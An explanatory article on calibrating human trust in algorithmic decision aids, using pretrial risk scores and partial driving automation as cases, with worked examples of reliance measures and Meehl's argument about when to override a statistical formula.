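# Trust calibration in algorithmic decision aids: when users over-rely on automated risk tools and when they ignore them

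## What does it mean to trust a decision aid the right amount?

A decision aid gives a person a score, a warning or a recommendation, or controls part of a machine's operation, while the person remains responsible for the decision. Two common examples are the pretrial risk score, which estimates for a judge whether a defendant will return to court and avoid a new arrest before trial, and the car that steers, accelerates and brakes while its driver watches the road. Both tools are usually right and sometimes badly wrong, and their users must decide each time whether to rely on them. Trust calibration is how closely a user's trust matches what the tool can do.

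### What the judge gets

Roughly two thirds of the counties in one 2019 survey used a pretrial risk assessment tool, according to *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021). The scores go to judges, who usually make a first decision on release in only a few minutes, according to *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021).

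A widely known tool of this kind, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is simple enough to work out by hand. It uses nine facts about a person's age, current charge and criminal record to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest. *Montana Pretrial Public Safety Assessment*, a sample report for judges from the Montana Court Administrator's Office, describes a 41-year-old arrested in April 2026 for trespass and theft. This person has a past misdemeanor conviction and a past sentence to incarceration, and nothing else that counts in the assessment.

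*Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the initiative that helps courts adopt the tool, includes tables showing how the scores are calculated. On the scale for missing court, the old conviction adds 1 point, and a total of 1 converts to a score of 2. On the scale for a new arrest, the misdemeanor adds 1 point and the past incarceration adds 2, and a total of 3 converts to a score of 3. The violence flag requires 4 points, and this defendant has 1. If the defendant were 22, their age would add 2 points to the new-arrest total and raise that score to 4. A pending charge would add 3 points, more than any other item on that scale.

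The weights come from logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each fact multiplies the odds of an outcome. According to Stanford Law School (2019), the developers then rounded those multipliers to make scoring easier and to help the tool work in new places.

Local officials turn scores into recommendations with a grid that matches each pair of scores to a level of supervision. In a California example, Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, the Montana defendant's scores would lead to the lightest level, which means court-date reminders and the conditions that the law requires of everyone. Someone with a 3 for missing court and a 6 for a new arrest would also have to check in by phone and visit an office once a month. The grid is a policy choice, so another county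 can attach different conditions to the same scores. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* limits the grid to the conditions of release. The judge decides whether to detain someone, and must still weigh the charge, what the lawyers and any victims report, and the defendant's work, family and housing.

The usual measure of how well such scores predict failure before trial (missing court, say) is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who failed than to a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that Desmarais and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, and found AUC values from 0.64 to 0.73. This means the tools put the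 pair in the wrong order about 27 to 36 percent of the time, counting a tie as half an error. The review rates this as mostly "good to excellent", which must mean good for a forecast of human behavior. Supporters of the tools reasonably reply that the fair comparison is with a hurried judge who has no tool.

The AUC describes only how well a tool ranks people. The error rate of a yes-or-no prediction also depends on the cutoff score. In the Calaveras figures, 91% of people with the lowest new-arrest score are likely to stay arrest-free, as are 47% of people with the highest score, 6. A judge who read every 6 as "this person will be arrested again" would be wrong nearly half the time. Lowering the cutoff to 5 would catch more of the people who are arrested again, but would also cause more false alarms.

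### What the driver gets

The driver's tool outputs the movement of the car, along with some displays and alerts, rather than a number. Engineers sort driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 and 4 matter here. *Levels of Automation*, a summary from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, says that at Level 2 the system helps continuously with both steering and speed, but "you drive, you monitor". At Level 4 the system drives and "you ride", within a limited service area, and the car needs no human driver. Waymo's robotaxis are the familiar example of driverless operation, and Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 cities with the service in September.

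Trust calibration is a question for drivers at Level 2, or partial driving automation, because a passenger in a robotaxi has no driving decisions to make. A Level 2 car can feel much like a Level 4 car for long stretches. Ford's BlueCruise, for instance, has a mode in which drivers may take their hands off the wheel. But a Level 2 driver must still notice when something goes wrong, and inattention does not shift that duty to the car. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard that defines the levels, assigns roles according to how the system is designed, regardless of how the driver behaves. In its example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver, and is neglecting the role.

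A judge follows a risk score by taking an action, such as signing a release order with the suggested conditions, while a driver follows a car's automation by not intervening. The driver can rely on it far too much for months before anything reveals the problem.

### Trust and reliance

In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that much later work builds on, Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance, which people treat as the same thing in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behavior. A person's beliefs about a tool shape their trust in it, that trust shapes their intention to rely on it, and they act on the intention if circumstances allow.

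Circumstances often keep people's reliance on an aid from matching their trust in it. A driver may trust the automation completely and still leave it off for a two-minute trip because switching it on is not worth the effort. A judge with a crowded docket may doubt a score and follow it anyway. Because workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance, Lee and See object to defining trust as a behavior. Someone who infers trust directly from what people do can mistake a busy user for a trusting one. Reliance can also be partial, as when a judge accepts a suggested release level but adds a condition.

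In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called relying on automation too much *misuse* and neglecting or underusing it *disuse*. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its crew failed to step in after the automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Because "misuse" can suggest deliberate abuse, the plainer terms *over-reliance* and *under-reliance* are preferable to misuse and disuse. Over-reliance covers both following a tool when it is wrong and leaving it unwatched where it can fail.

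Parasuraman and Riley argue that much under-reliance comes from false alarms, which occur because designers forget how rare the thing they want to detect is. The point applies to courts. Desmarais, Monahan and Austin estimate that typically no more than 1% to 3% of people on pretrial release are rearrested for a violent crime, so a violence flag will almost certainly be a false alarm for most of the people flagged. A judge who notices this may start ignoring the flag, even if flagged people really are more dangerous on average.

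### Calibration, resolution and specificity

What would the right amount of trust look like? Lee and See describe it with three properties.

*Calibration* is the match between a user's trust in a tool and the tool's capability. Trust that exceeds the tool's capability is overtrust and leads to over-reliance, while trust that falls short of it is distrust and leads to under-reliance. A judge could make either mistake with the Calaveras scores. A judge who thinks a new-arrest score of 6 makes an arrest nearly certain overtrusts the tool, since almost half of the people with that score are likely to stay arrest-free. A judge who dismisses the scores as noise distrusts it, since the arrest-free rate falls by 44 percentage points from the lowest score to the highest.

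Statisticians use "calibration" to describe a tool's probabilities rather than a user's trust. A tool is calibrated in this sense if its percentages come true, so that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to reoffend. This depends on the population as well as the tool. It is also separate from the AUC, because a tool that reported double everyone's true risk would still rank people in the same order. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report this kind of calibration. The omission matters because the same score can correspond to different success rates in different places. Montana's report gives a person who scores 2 for missing court a 90% chance of appearing, while the Calaveras matrix gives 85%. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research warns in its *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* that a county that has just adopted the PSA does not know its own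 rates. A judge there who treats borrowed percentages as rough has calibrated trust in the tool, even though its probabilities may be off. A judge can also read far too much into percentages that are exactly right.

*Resolution* is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of sentencing tools in which the AUC in the larger studies ranged from 0.57, barely better than a coin toss, to 0.75. A judge who gave about the same weight to scores from the worst and best of these tools would have poor resolution. People seem to differ a good deal in their resolution. In several of the experiments that Lee and See review, some participants' trust changed substantially as the automation got better or worse, while others' hardly changed.

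*Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show why it matters. In each, a Ford in hands-free mode struck a stationary vehicle at night at more than 70 miles per hour, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), concluded that such conditions were likely beyond what the cars' collision avoidance systems could handle. Hours of smooth lane-keeping are good evidence that a car can keep its lane but no evidence that it will stop for a stalled car in the dark. A driver with high functional specificity would trust the steering but not the braking, and one with high temporal specificity would trust the whole system less after nightfall or on entering a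 work zone.

Trusting a risk score the right amount also requires knowing what it estimates. For a defendant charged with domestic violence, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates the chance of any new arrest and of an arrest for a violent crime. It doesn't estimate the danger to a particular partner, which may be what the judge most wants to know.

### Why the right average is not enough

How well a user decides with a tool depends on which recommendations they follow, as well as how many. A single level of trust, such as following a tool 80% of the time because it is right 80% of the time, is therefore not enough. Suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right, and overriding a wrong one always produces the right decision. Three users who each follow the tool 80 times can get very different numbers of decisions right, as the first three rows show.

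| User | Follows when tool is right | Follows when tool is wrong | Overrides when tool is right | Overrides when tool is wrong | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides only the errors | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Overrides 20 cases at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 68 |
| Overrides only good advice | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Never overrides | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 80 |

The first three users are equally well calibrated by the crude standard, but their results range from perfect to worse than having no judgment at all. The user who follows every recommendation relies too much by that standard, yet does better than two of those three. Formal measures of reliance are therefore based on what a user does when the tool is right and when it is wrong, not only on how often the user agrees with it.

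An older experiment is also evidence against thinking of trust as one overall level. Lee and See describe a 1993 study by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure how prone people were to complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the people *more* prone to complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, while those less prone caught only 18.7%. Lee and See call this unexpected and tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation. A single odd result is weak evidence, but it does not fit the idea that general suspicion makes people better supervisors.

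To tell good recommendations from bad ones, a user can draw on the three kinds of information that Lee and See say can support trust: the tool's *performance* (its track record), its *process* (how it works) and its *purpose* (what its designers built it for). A track record mostly gives an average, but knowing how the tool works can show a user where errors are likely. For example, anyone who reads the PSA's points tables can see that a 40-year-old with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge gets the lowest possible score on both scales, and only 2 of the 4 points needed to trigger the violence flag. The tool's promoters point out this kind of case, and many counties tell judges to consider stricter conditions for such defendants whatever the score.

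The judge may also know facts about the case that the tool does not use. Occasionally such a fact is decisive enough to reverse the prediction, which psychologists call a broken-leg exception. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge's extra information comes mixed with noise, such as a defendant's demeanor or the judge's own fatigue, and judges can find it hard to tell an informative detail from a merely vivid one. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research advises counties to limit the kinds of case in which judges depart from the grid, because it fears that exceptions will become so common that they undermine the rule, the concern in the table's second row.

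## How can we tell whether someone relies on a tool too much or too little?

Counting how often a user follows right and wrong advice doesn't show what the user would have decided alone. A judge who releases a defendant with a low risk score may have changed their mind because of the score, or may have decided on release before seeing it. Only the change of mind is clear evidence of reliance. Researchers therefore try to record a person's own answer before showing them the tool's.

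### Decide, see the advice, decide again

In the usual experiment, a participant decides a case alone, sees the tool's advice, and then gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. The design comes from research on advice between people, where it is called the judge-advisor system. The "judge" is whoever makes the decision.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) based two measures on this design in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. In their online experiment, 200 people each read 16 hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or fake. After each answer, they saw a computer model's verdict and could change their answer. Half of them also saw which words had influenced the model most.

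If a question has only two possible answers and the user and the tool disagree at first, exactly one of them is right. The user then either switches to the tool's answer or keeps their own, which gives four possible outcomes.

| User's first answer | Tool's advice | User switches | User stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct AI-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Incorrect AI-reliance (over-reliance) | Correct self-reliance |

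Schemmer and colleagues turn each row into a rate. *Relative AI-reliance*, or RAIR, is how often the user accepts a correction:

RAIR = cases where the user was wrong, the tool was right and the user switched ÷ all cases where the user was wrong and the tool was right

*Relative self-reliance*, or RSR, is how often the user holds on to a right answer against wrong advice:

RSR = cases where the user was right, the tool was wrong and the user stayed ÷ all cases where the user was right and the tool was wrong

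Despite the names, the rates work for any tool that gives advice, including a points table like the Public Safety Assessment's. Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will achieve this in practice, because some of a tool's errors follow no pattern that a person could spot.

### Two users with the same agreement rate

Suppose a tool is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and two users, A and B, would each be right in the same 65 cases if they worked alone. Both keep their first answer whenever the tool agrees with it.

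| Who is right at first | Cases | A switches | A ends up right | B switches | B ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 55 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Only the tool | 25 | 15 | 15 | 21 | 21 |
| Only the user | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 21 | 74 | 21 | 86 |

User A has a RAIR of 15/25, or 60%, and an RSR of 4/10, or 40%. User B has a RAIR of 84% and an RSR of 100%. B gets 12 more cases right than A, though both end up agreeing with the tool in 86 cases (65 where they agreed from the start and 21 where they switched to its answer). Someone who always followed the tool would get 80 cases right, six more than A and six fewer than B.

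A's two rates add up to exactly 100% because A switches in 60% of disagreements whether the tool is right or wrong. RAIR and RSR will sum to about 100% for any user whose switching is unrelated to whether the tool is right. Only the excess over 100% is a sign that the user can tell good advice from bad.

In the hotel-review study, participants who saw only the verdicts had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues interpreted the RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. But these participants switched in about 30% of cases when the advice was right and 28% when it was wrong, which looks more like a general reluctance to switch. Among those who also saw the influential words, RAIR rose to 38.9% while RSR fell only slightly, to 69.5%. This is better, though still weak, evidence that participants could tell right advice from wrong.

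*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger body of data. It pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to predicting rearrest. People and tools disagreed at first in about a third of cases. People adopted the tool's answer in 34% of the disagreements where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of those where it was wrong. These rates add up to 114%, compared with the 100% expected if people could not tell when the tool was right, so they had some ability to do so. But they kept their own answers too often to do better than someone who always sided with the tool. In every 100 cases, the tool was right in about 21 disagreements and wrong in about 13. The rates above imply that people got 17 or 18 of these disagreements right, whereas always siding with the tool would have given 21 right answers.

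Both rates are needed to judge whether a change in a tool's design has helped. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that pointed to features of the case. But they also lowered RSR, so part of the apparent gain came from people switching to the tool's advice more often. A single overall score can hide this effect, because when a tool is right most of the time, anything that makes people follow its advice more often will raise the score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice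 from wrong.

### When the advice is a number

Someone who estimates a probability or a quantity can move part of the way toward the advice, so counting switches does not work. Researchers use the *weight of advice* instead, which is the share of the distance to the advice that the user covers:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a probation officer puts someone's chance of rearrest at 30%, sees a tool's estimate of 50%, and settles on 38%. The officer has moved 8 of the 20 points toward the tool's estimate, giving its advice a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it outright.

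A weight of advice of 0.4 measures how much an officer relies on a tool, but whether that is too much or too little depends on how accurate each of them is. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models people as giving advice a weight of *V*/(*V* + *T*), where *V* is the variance (roughly, the average squared error) they expect of their own estimate and *T* is the variance they expect of the tool's. This is also the best weight if those expectations are accurate and the two make unrelated errors. If the officer and the tool are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the tool's typical error is half the officer's, *V* is four times *T* and the best weight is 0.8, so an officer at 0.4 relies on the tool far too little. The same 0.4 would be too much if the tool were much less accurate than the officer.

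Weight of advice also depends on how researchers calculate it. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people forecast figures for a city manager's tasks and gave them advice under one of three labels. The average weight was 0.38 for a company's AI, 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. Those averages limit every weight to between 0 and 1 and leave out cases where the first forecast was already close to the advice, because dividing by a tiny distance gives extreme values. A regression on the pooled data gives 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for each of the other two. The human expert has the highest weight by one method and the company's AI by the other, so a small difference in weight of advice is poor evidence that people prefer one kind of advisor.

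### Too little reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

One way to judge whether a user should trust a tool more or less is to count errors, for example ten of under-reliance and six of over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that this can lead researchers to contradict themselves. If people with a tool do better than people alone but worse than the tool, they seem to rely on it too little. Yet in several experiments with this result, researchers diagnosed over-reliance because they traced most of the losses to people accepting wrong advice.

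Guo and colleagues define a user's *reliance level* as the share of initial disagreements in which the user ends up with the tool's answer. For both A and B it is 21 out of 35, or 60%. They then compare the user's score with three others:

- The *baseline* is the better of two blanket policies, always following the tool and never following it. Here it is 80.
- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks the likelier answer in each case. If that information is always enough to settle who is right, the benchmark is 90, because in the other ten cases both answers are wrong.
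- The third is the best score that this ideal decision-maker could get with the user's own reliance level. With 21 switches, all of them spent on the 25 cases where only the tool is right, it is 86.

The gap between 90 and 86 is the *reliance loss*, the loss from switching too rarely or too often. It is four cases for both users, because each switches in only 21 of the 35 disagreements and the ideal decision-maker would switch in 25. The gap between 86 and the user's actual score is the *discrimination loss*, the loss from switching in the wrong cases. It is 12 cases for A and none for B. To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is ten cases here. By this measure, A relies on the tool slightly too little, but A's main problem is not knowing when to rely on it.

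That verdict depends on the benchmark of 90, which may be too high. Suppose nothing in the case files distinguishes the 25 disagreements where the tool is right from the 10 where the user is. The best policy is then to follow the tool every time, which scores 80, and the best anyone can expect at a 60% reliance level is 74, which is A's score. A's shortfall is now six cases, all due to relying too little, even though A's decisions haven't changed. Real experiments have this problem too, since participants may see hundreds of unique cases. Guo and colleagues mainly use an estimate that gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, and they check their conclusions against a more cautious one.

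Guo and colleagues used their method to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with a tool's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people over-rely on the tool. Guo and colleagues found that people relied on it more than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the tool on the wrong questions, and a general warning to trust it less would do little to fix that.

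Schemmer and colleagues propose counting reliance as appropriate only if the user and tool together outperform both the user alone and the tool alone. User B passes this test, but user A fails it, as did the participants in the hotel-review experiment. Passing also depends on what the user can add. A user who knows nothing that a better tool doesn't can at best match it, by following it every time, and would fail the test despite making the best possible use of the tool.

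### What these measures miss

Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure it. Ten used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, measuring whether the user's final answer followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, regardless of what the user first thought. Another ten used RAIR and RSR or similar measures. The last two measured whether the tool's influence on the user was beneficial or harmful.

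The choice can greatly change the over-reliance rate. On the traditional view, user A's rate is 80%, because A ends up with the tool's answer in 16 of the 20 cases where it is wrong. A started out right in 10 of those cases and switched to the tool's answer in 6, so counting only those 10 gives 60%. A formula in the review's appendix divides the 6 switches by all 35 initial disagreements, which gives 17%. User B never abandons a right answer but still has a rate of 50% on the traditional view, because B and the tool make the same mistake in 10 cases.

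Twenty of the 22 experiments studied lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated tool. Their results may therefore be a poor guide to how an experienced judge would treat a real risk score.

A questionnaire about trust is not a good substitute for these measures, although it would be far easier to run. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured people's trust in an AI system and willingness to believe it on a single scale. It reports a correlation of 0.425 between their answers and how often they followed the system's advice, so the answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. In the hotel-review experiment, RAIR differed by nine percentage points between the two groups, while their average trust was almost the same (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale). Both results fit Lee and See's distinction between trust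 and reliance. Raees and Papangelis add that people may express high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them.

Measures based on behavior also miss many cases, because they can't show whether someone relied on the tool when the two agreed from the start, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. In the example, the user and the tool agree from the start in 65 of 100 cases, including ten where both are wrong and the tool's agreement may have stopped the user from reconsidering. That can leave few cases to measure. A's and B's RSR are each based on ten, and a more accurate tool would leave fewer. Schemmer and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing reviews so that their model, which was 86% accurate overall, was wrong half the time. But always following the model on those reviews would have made participants slightly less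 accurate than they were alone, so their reluctance to switch was not a bad policy.

Court files that contain only the score and the judge's order also do not show what the judge would have done without the score, and nobody learns whether a detained person would have been rearrested if released. The design suits driving even less, because a driver supervising a car's steering never commits to an answer before the car acts.

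Asking people for an answer before they see a tool's advice can also change what they do next, which is why some designers recommend it as a remedy. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which some participants predicted rearrest before seeing a tool's prediction and others saw it from the start. Those who decided first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Rates from decide-first experiments may therefore not apply to a courtroom where the score is on the first page of the file. The first answer may also depend on the tool. After von Felten and colleagues had registered their plan for an experiment on diagnosing diseases, they noticed that repeated contact with the tool could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice. Someone who has learned to answer as the tool does will disagree with it less, and RAIR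 and RSR don't measure that form of reliance.

Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that trust calibration and appropriate reliance are different concepts, but that researchers measure them in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often people follow a tool's predictions. If so, such research cannot test whether well-calibrated trust leads to appropriate reliance. Measuring trust separately would avoid this problem. The modest correlation between trust questionnaires and behavior suggests that the link between trust and reliance is weaker than many designers assume.

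Benk and Sokol also object that these measures need a known right answer and goals fixed in advance. They imagine a hiker who asks a tool which of two paths to take as a storm approaches. The tool recommends the left path because it is correctly identified as shorter, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is hurt. The usual measures would still count this as correct reliance. Benk and Sokol make the same criticism of Guo and colleagues, whose ideal decision-maker must know what every outcome is worth. Some researchers are looking for substitutes for a right answer. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (Vardi and Sedoc, 2026) tests whether a language model's recommendation stays the same under repetition, rewording and changes of context, though a stable recommendation can still be a bad one.

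The objection applies only partly to risk scores. Records show whether a released defendant missed court or was arrested again, so RAIR and RSR can measure how well someone uses a score to predict those events. Benk and Sokol accept such measures for well-defined problems. But a judge must also decide how much risk justifies detention, and reliance rates can't measure whether that decision is right.

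## When is a case a real exception to the formula?

A user who departs from a tool's advice usually thinks this case is different, and sometimes it is. The standard example comes from Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared expert judgment with formulas. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 0.90 chance of going to the movies on a Friday night. A researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The cast will almost certainly keep the professor at home, so sticking with 0.90 would be absurd. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare for anyone to have included them.

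### Why most exceptions are not like a broken leg

The example is easy to abuse, since almost any hunch can pass for a broken leg. In a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl gave four reasons why the professor's case is so clear:

- The fracture is an objective fact that anyone can check.
- Its effect is nearly certain. People in hip casts don't go to the movies.
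- The effect holds for all kinds of people, whatever their age or taste in films.
- Predicting the effect takes no doubtful theory.

Meehl's contrasting case is a patient called Jones, whom a formula gives a 0.75 chance of responding to therapy. The staff want to reclassify him because of a theory about his mother. They are inferring the supposed fact rather than observing it. Its effect on therapy is uncertain and may depend on what else is true of Jones, and other psychologists would dispute the theory. Meehl would overrule the formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom.

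Courts see both kinds of case. Suppose a defendant is scored as likely to miss court because of two missed hearings, but jail records show that the defendant was in custody in another county on both dates. A judge can verify that and doesn't need a theory to see that the score is too high. A judge who discounts the score because the defendant seemed sorry is acting much more like Jones's staff.

Before considering the theory about Jones's mother, the staff should think Jones three times as likely to respond as to fail. They should predict failure only if, among patients with Jones's score, the trait they have noticed is more than three times as common in those who fail as in those who respond. If 60% of the failures and 15% of the responders have the trait, Jones's chance of failing rises from 25% to 57%, and the staff are right to overrule the formula.

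But this assumes that they can always tell who has the trait. If they are right only 80% of the time, they will think they see it in 56% of the failures and 29% of the responders. Jones's chance of failing is then 39%, and the formula's prediction should stand. This problem doesn't arise with a broken leg, because an X-ray shows whether the leg is broken.

### How often an override must be right

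The same reasoning applies to a whole caseload. Suppose a tool that gives yes-or-no answers is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a user overrides it 100 times. Each override of a wrong answer gains one right decision, and each override of a right answer loses one. If the user picks the 100 cases at random, about 20 will be tool errors and 80 will not, leaving about 740 right decisions. To break even, 50 of the 100 must be tool errors, which is 2.5 times the tool's overall error rate. If 70 are, the total rises to 840.

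Real exceptions are harder to identify when the tool is more accurate. If a tool is right 90% of the time, a user who overrides it must pick cases where it is wrong at least half the time, which is five times its overall error rate. The evidence needed also varies between cases scored by the same tool. At Calaveras County's highest new-arrest score, where the odds of a new arrest are close to even, a judge needs only slight extra evidence to predict that a particular defendant will stay arrest-free. At the lowest score, where 91% of defendants stay arrest-free, predicting an arrest requires a fact about ten times as common among those who are arrested again as among those who aren't.

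A break-even point of one half also requires both kinds of mistake to be equally bad, and often they aren't. A driver who slows down unnecessarily loses very little, while one who fails to slow for a stalled car may die. If the second mistake is 1,000 times as bad as the first, slowing down is the better choice whenever the chance of a stalled car is above about one in a thousand. Meehl's rule is therefore a poor guide for drivers, who should override a Level 2 system on mere suspicion.

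Judges can do serious harm by detaining or releasing the wrong person, and people disagree about how many needless detentions are worth one prevented crime. A judge who thinks the trade-off behind a tool's recommendations is wrong has good reason to want a different cutoff. Overriding individual recommendations is a clumsy substitute, because it corrects the trade-off only when the judge happens to think of it.

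### Experts who could overrule a formula

In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed evidence on whether experts meet this standard. "Actuarial" here means based on recorded rates of past outcomes. In one series of studies, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 judges to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using a personality test. His rule added three of the test's scores, subtracted two others and compared the result with a cutoff. On 861 patients, the rule was right 70% of the time, while the judges averaged 62% and the best reached 67%.

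In a follow-up, some of the judges saw the rule's answer for each patient, knew its overall accuracy, and could use it or not. They generally improved a little, but none was as accurate as the rule, so each would have done better by always following it.

The review's other example of experts with a formula in hand is a small study of brain damage. Leli and Filskov (1984), in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, gave five experienced clinicians and five interns the intelligence-test results of 24 people, half of whom had brain damage. A formula compared each person's IQ with what their education and occupation would lead one to expect, and it classified 20 of the 24 correctly, or 83%. Working alone, the clinicians scored 58% and the interns 63%. When they also saw the formula's verdicts, the clinicians rose to 75% and the interns to 68%. (The original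 table has the interns at 16 of 24, which is 67%.)

This is weaker evidence against overriding than it looks. Leli and Filskov counted a group as right on a case only if at least four of its five members gave the right answer, which can make a group look worse than the people in it. Individually, two of the clinicians who saw the formula's verdicts matched its score of 20 out of 24, and a third got 21, though one extra case could easily be luck. Still, the study gives little reason to think an experienced clinician who relies on the formula will do worse than the formula alone. Goldberg's results are better evidence for never overriding.

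Meehl also proposed a way to decide when experts could overrule the formula. They would record how confident they were in each judgment, and someone would later check whether the judgments they felt surest about beat the formula. If so, experts could overrule it whenever they were that sure. Meehl ends the 1954 book by making the same demand of a clinician who says "This time I'm surer", who should have to show how often such feelings have been right.

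Leli and Filskov's study gives rough evidence on this, because participants rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The correlation between confidence and accuracy averaged only 0.19 for interns and 0.13 for clinicians among those working without the formula. The averages rose to 0.50 and 0.27 when participants could see the formula's output. These figures cover every case, not just those where participants disagreed with the formula, so they don't test Meehl's proposal directly. But they suggest that unaided experts have a weak sense of when they are right.

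### What 136 comparisons say about overrides

A much larger body of evidence compares predictions that experts and formulas made independently. The best-known summary, *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000), is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and human behavior, on outcomes from parole violation and violence to success in military training. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the experts in 8, and the two were roughly tied in the other 64. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives an earlier account of the meta-analysis.

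"Clearly" means a gap of about ten percentage points, such as 60% against 50%, so some of the ties may be smaller differences that would matter in practice. A 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar split. Of its 48 comparisons, 52% favored statistical methods, 10% favored clinicians, and 38% were about even, according to Recht (2025) in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*.

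Grove and Meehl looked for a pattern in the eight studies where experts beat the formula, which might have shown when people should trust their own judgment. They found nothing in common in the subject or the type of expert, and attributed the results to chance and to the extra information that experts often had. They may be right, but eight studies are too few to rule out some area where experts really are more accurate.

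In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the information the formula had and more, and in none did the formula have more than the experts. This matters for broken-leg cases, where an expert knows something the formula doesn't, because the experts' extra information seldom put them clearly ahead.

Grove and Meehl conclude that when experts override a formula, they tend to be wrong. An expert and a formula are right equally often when they agree, so an expert who was right in most of the disagreements would be more accurate overall. But experts are rarely more accurate than the formula. For the studies that ended in ties, it is fairer to conclude that the overrides were right about as often as they were wrong.

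This applies to all disagreements together, and few of them may involve anything like a broken leg. Grove and Meehl suspect that most arise because experts weight the same facts worse than the formula does, and do so inconsistently. Suppose 10 of the 100 overrides in the earlier example rest on a clear special fact, and 8 of these are right. The other 90 are ordinary differences of opinion, and 27 are right.

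| Overrides the user makes | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| All 100 | 770 |
| None | 800 |
| Only the 10 based on a clear special fact | 806 |
| Only the 90 ordinary disagreements | 764 |

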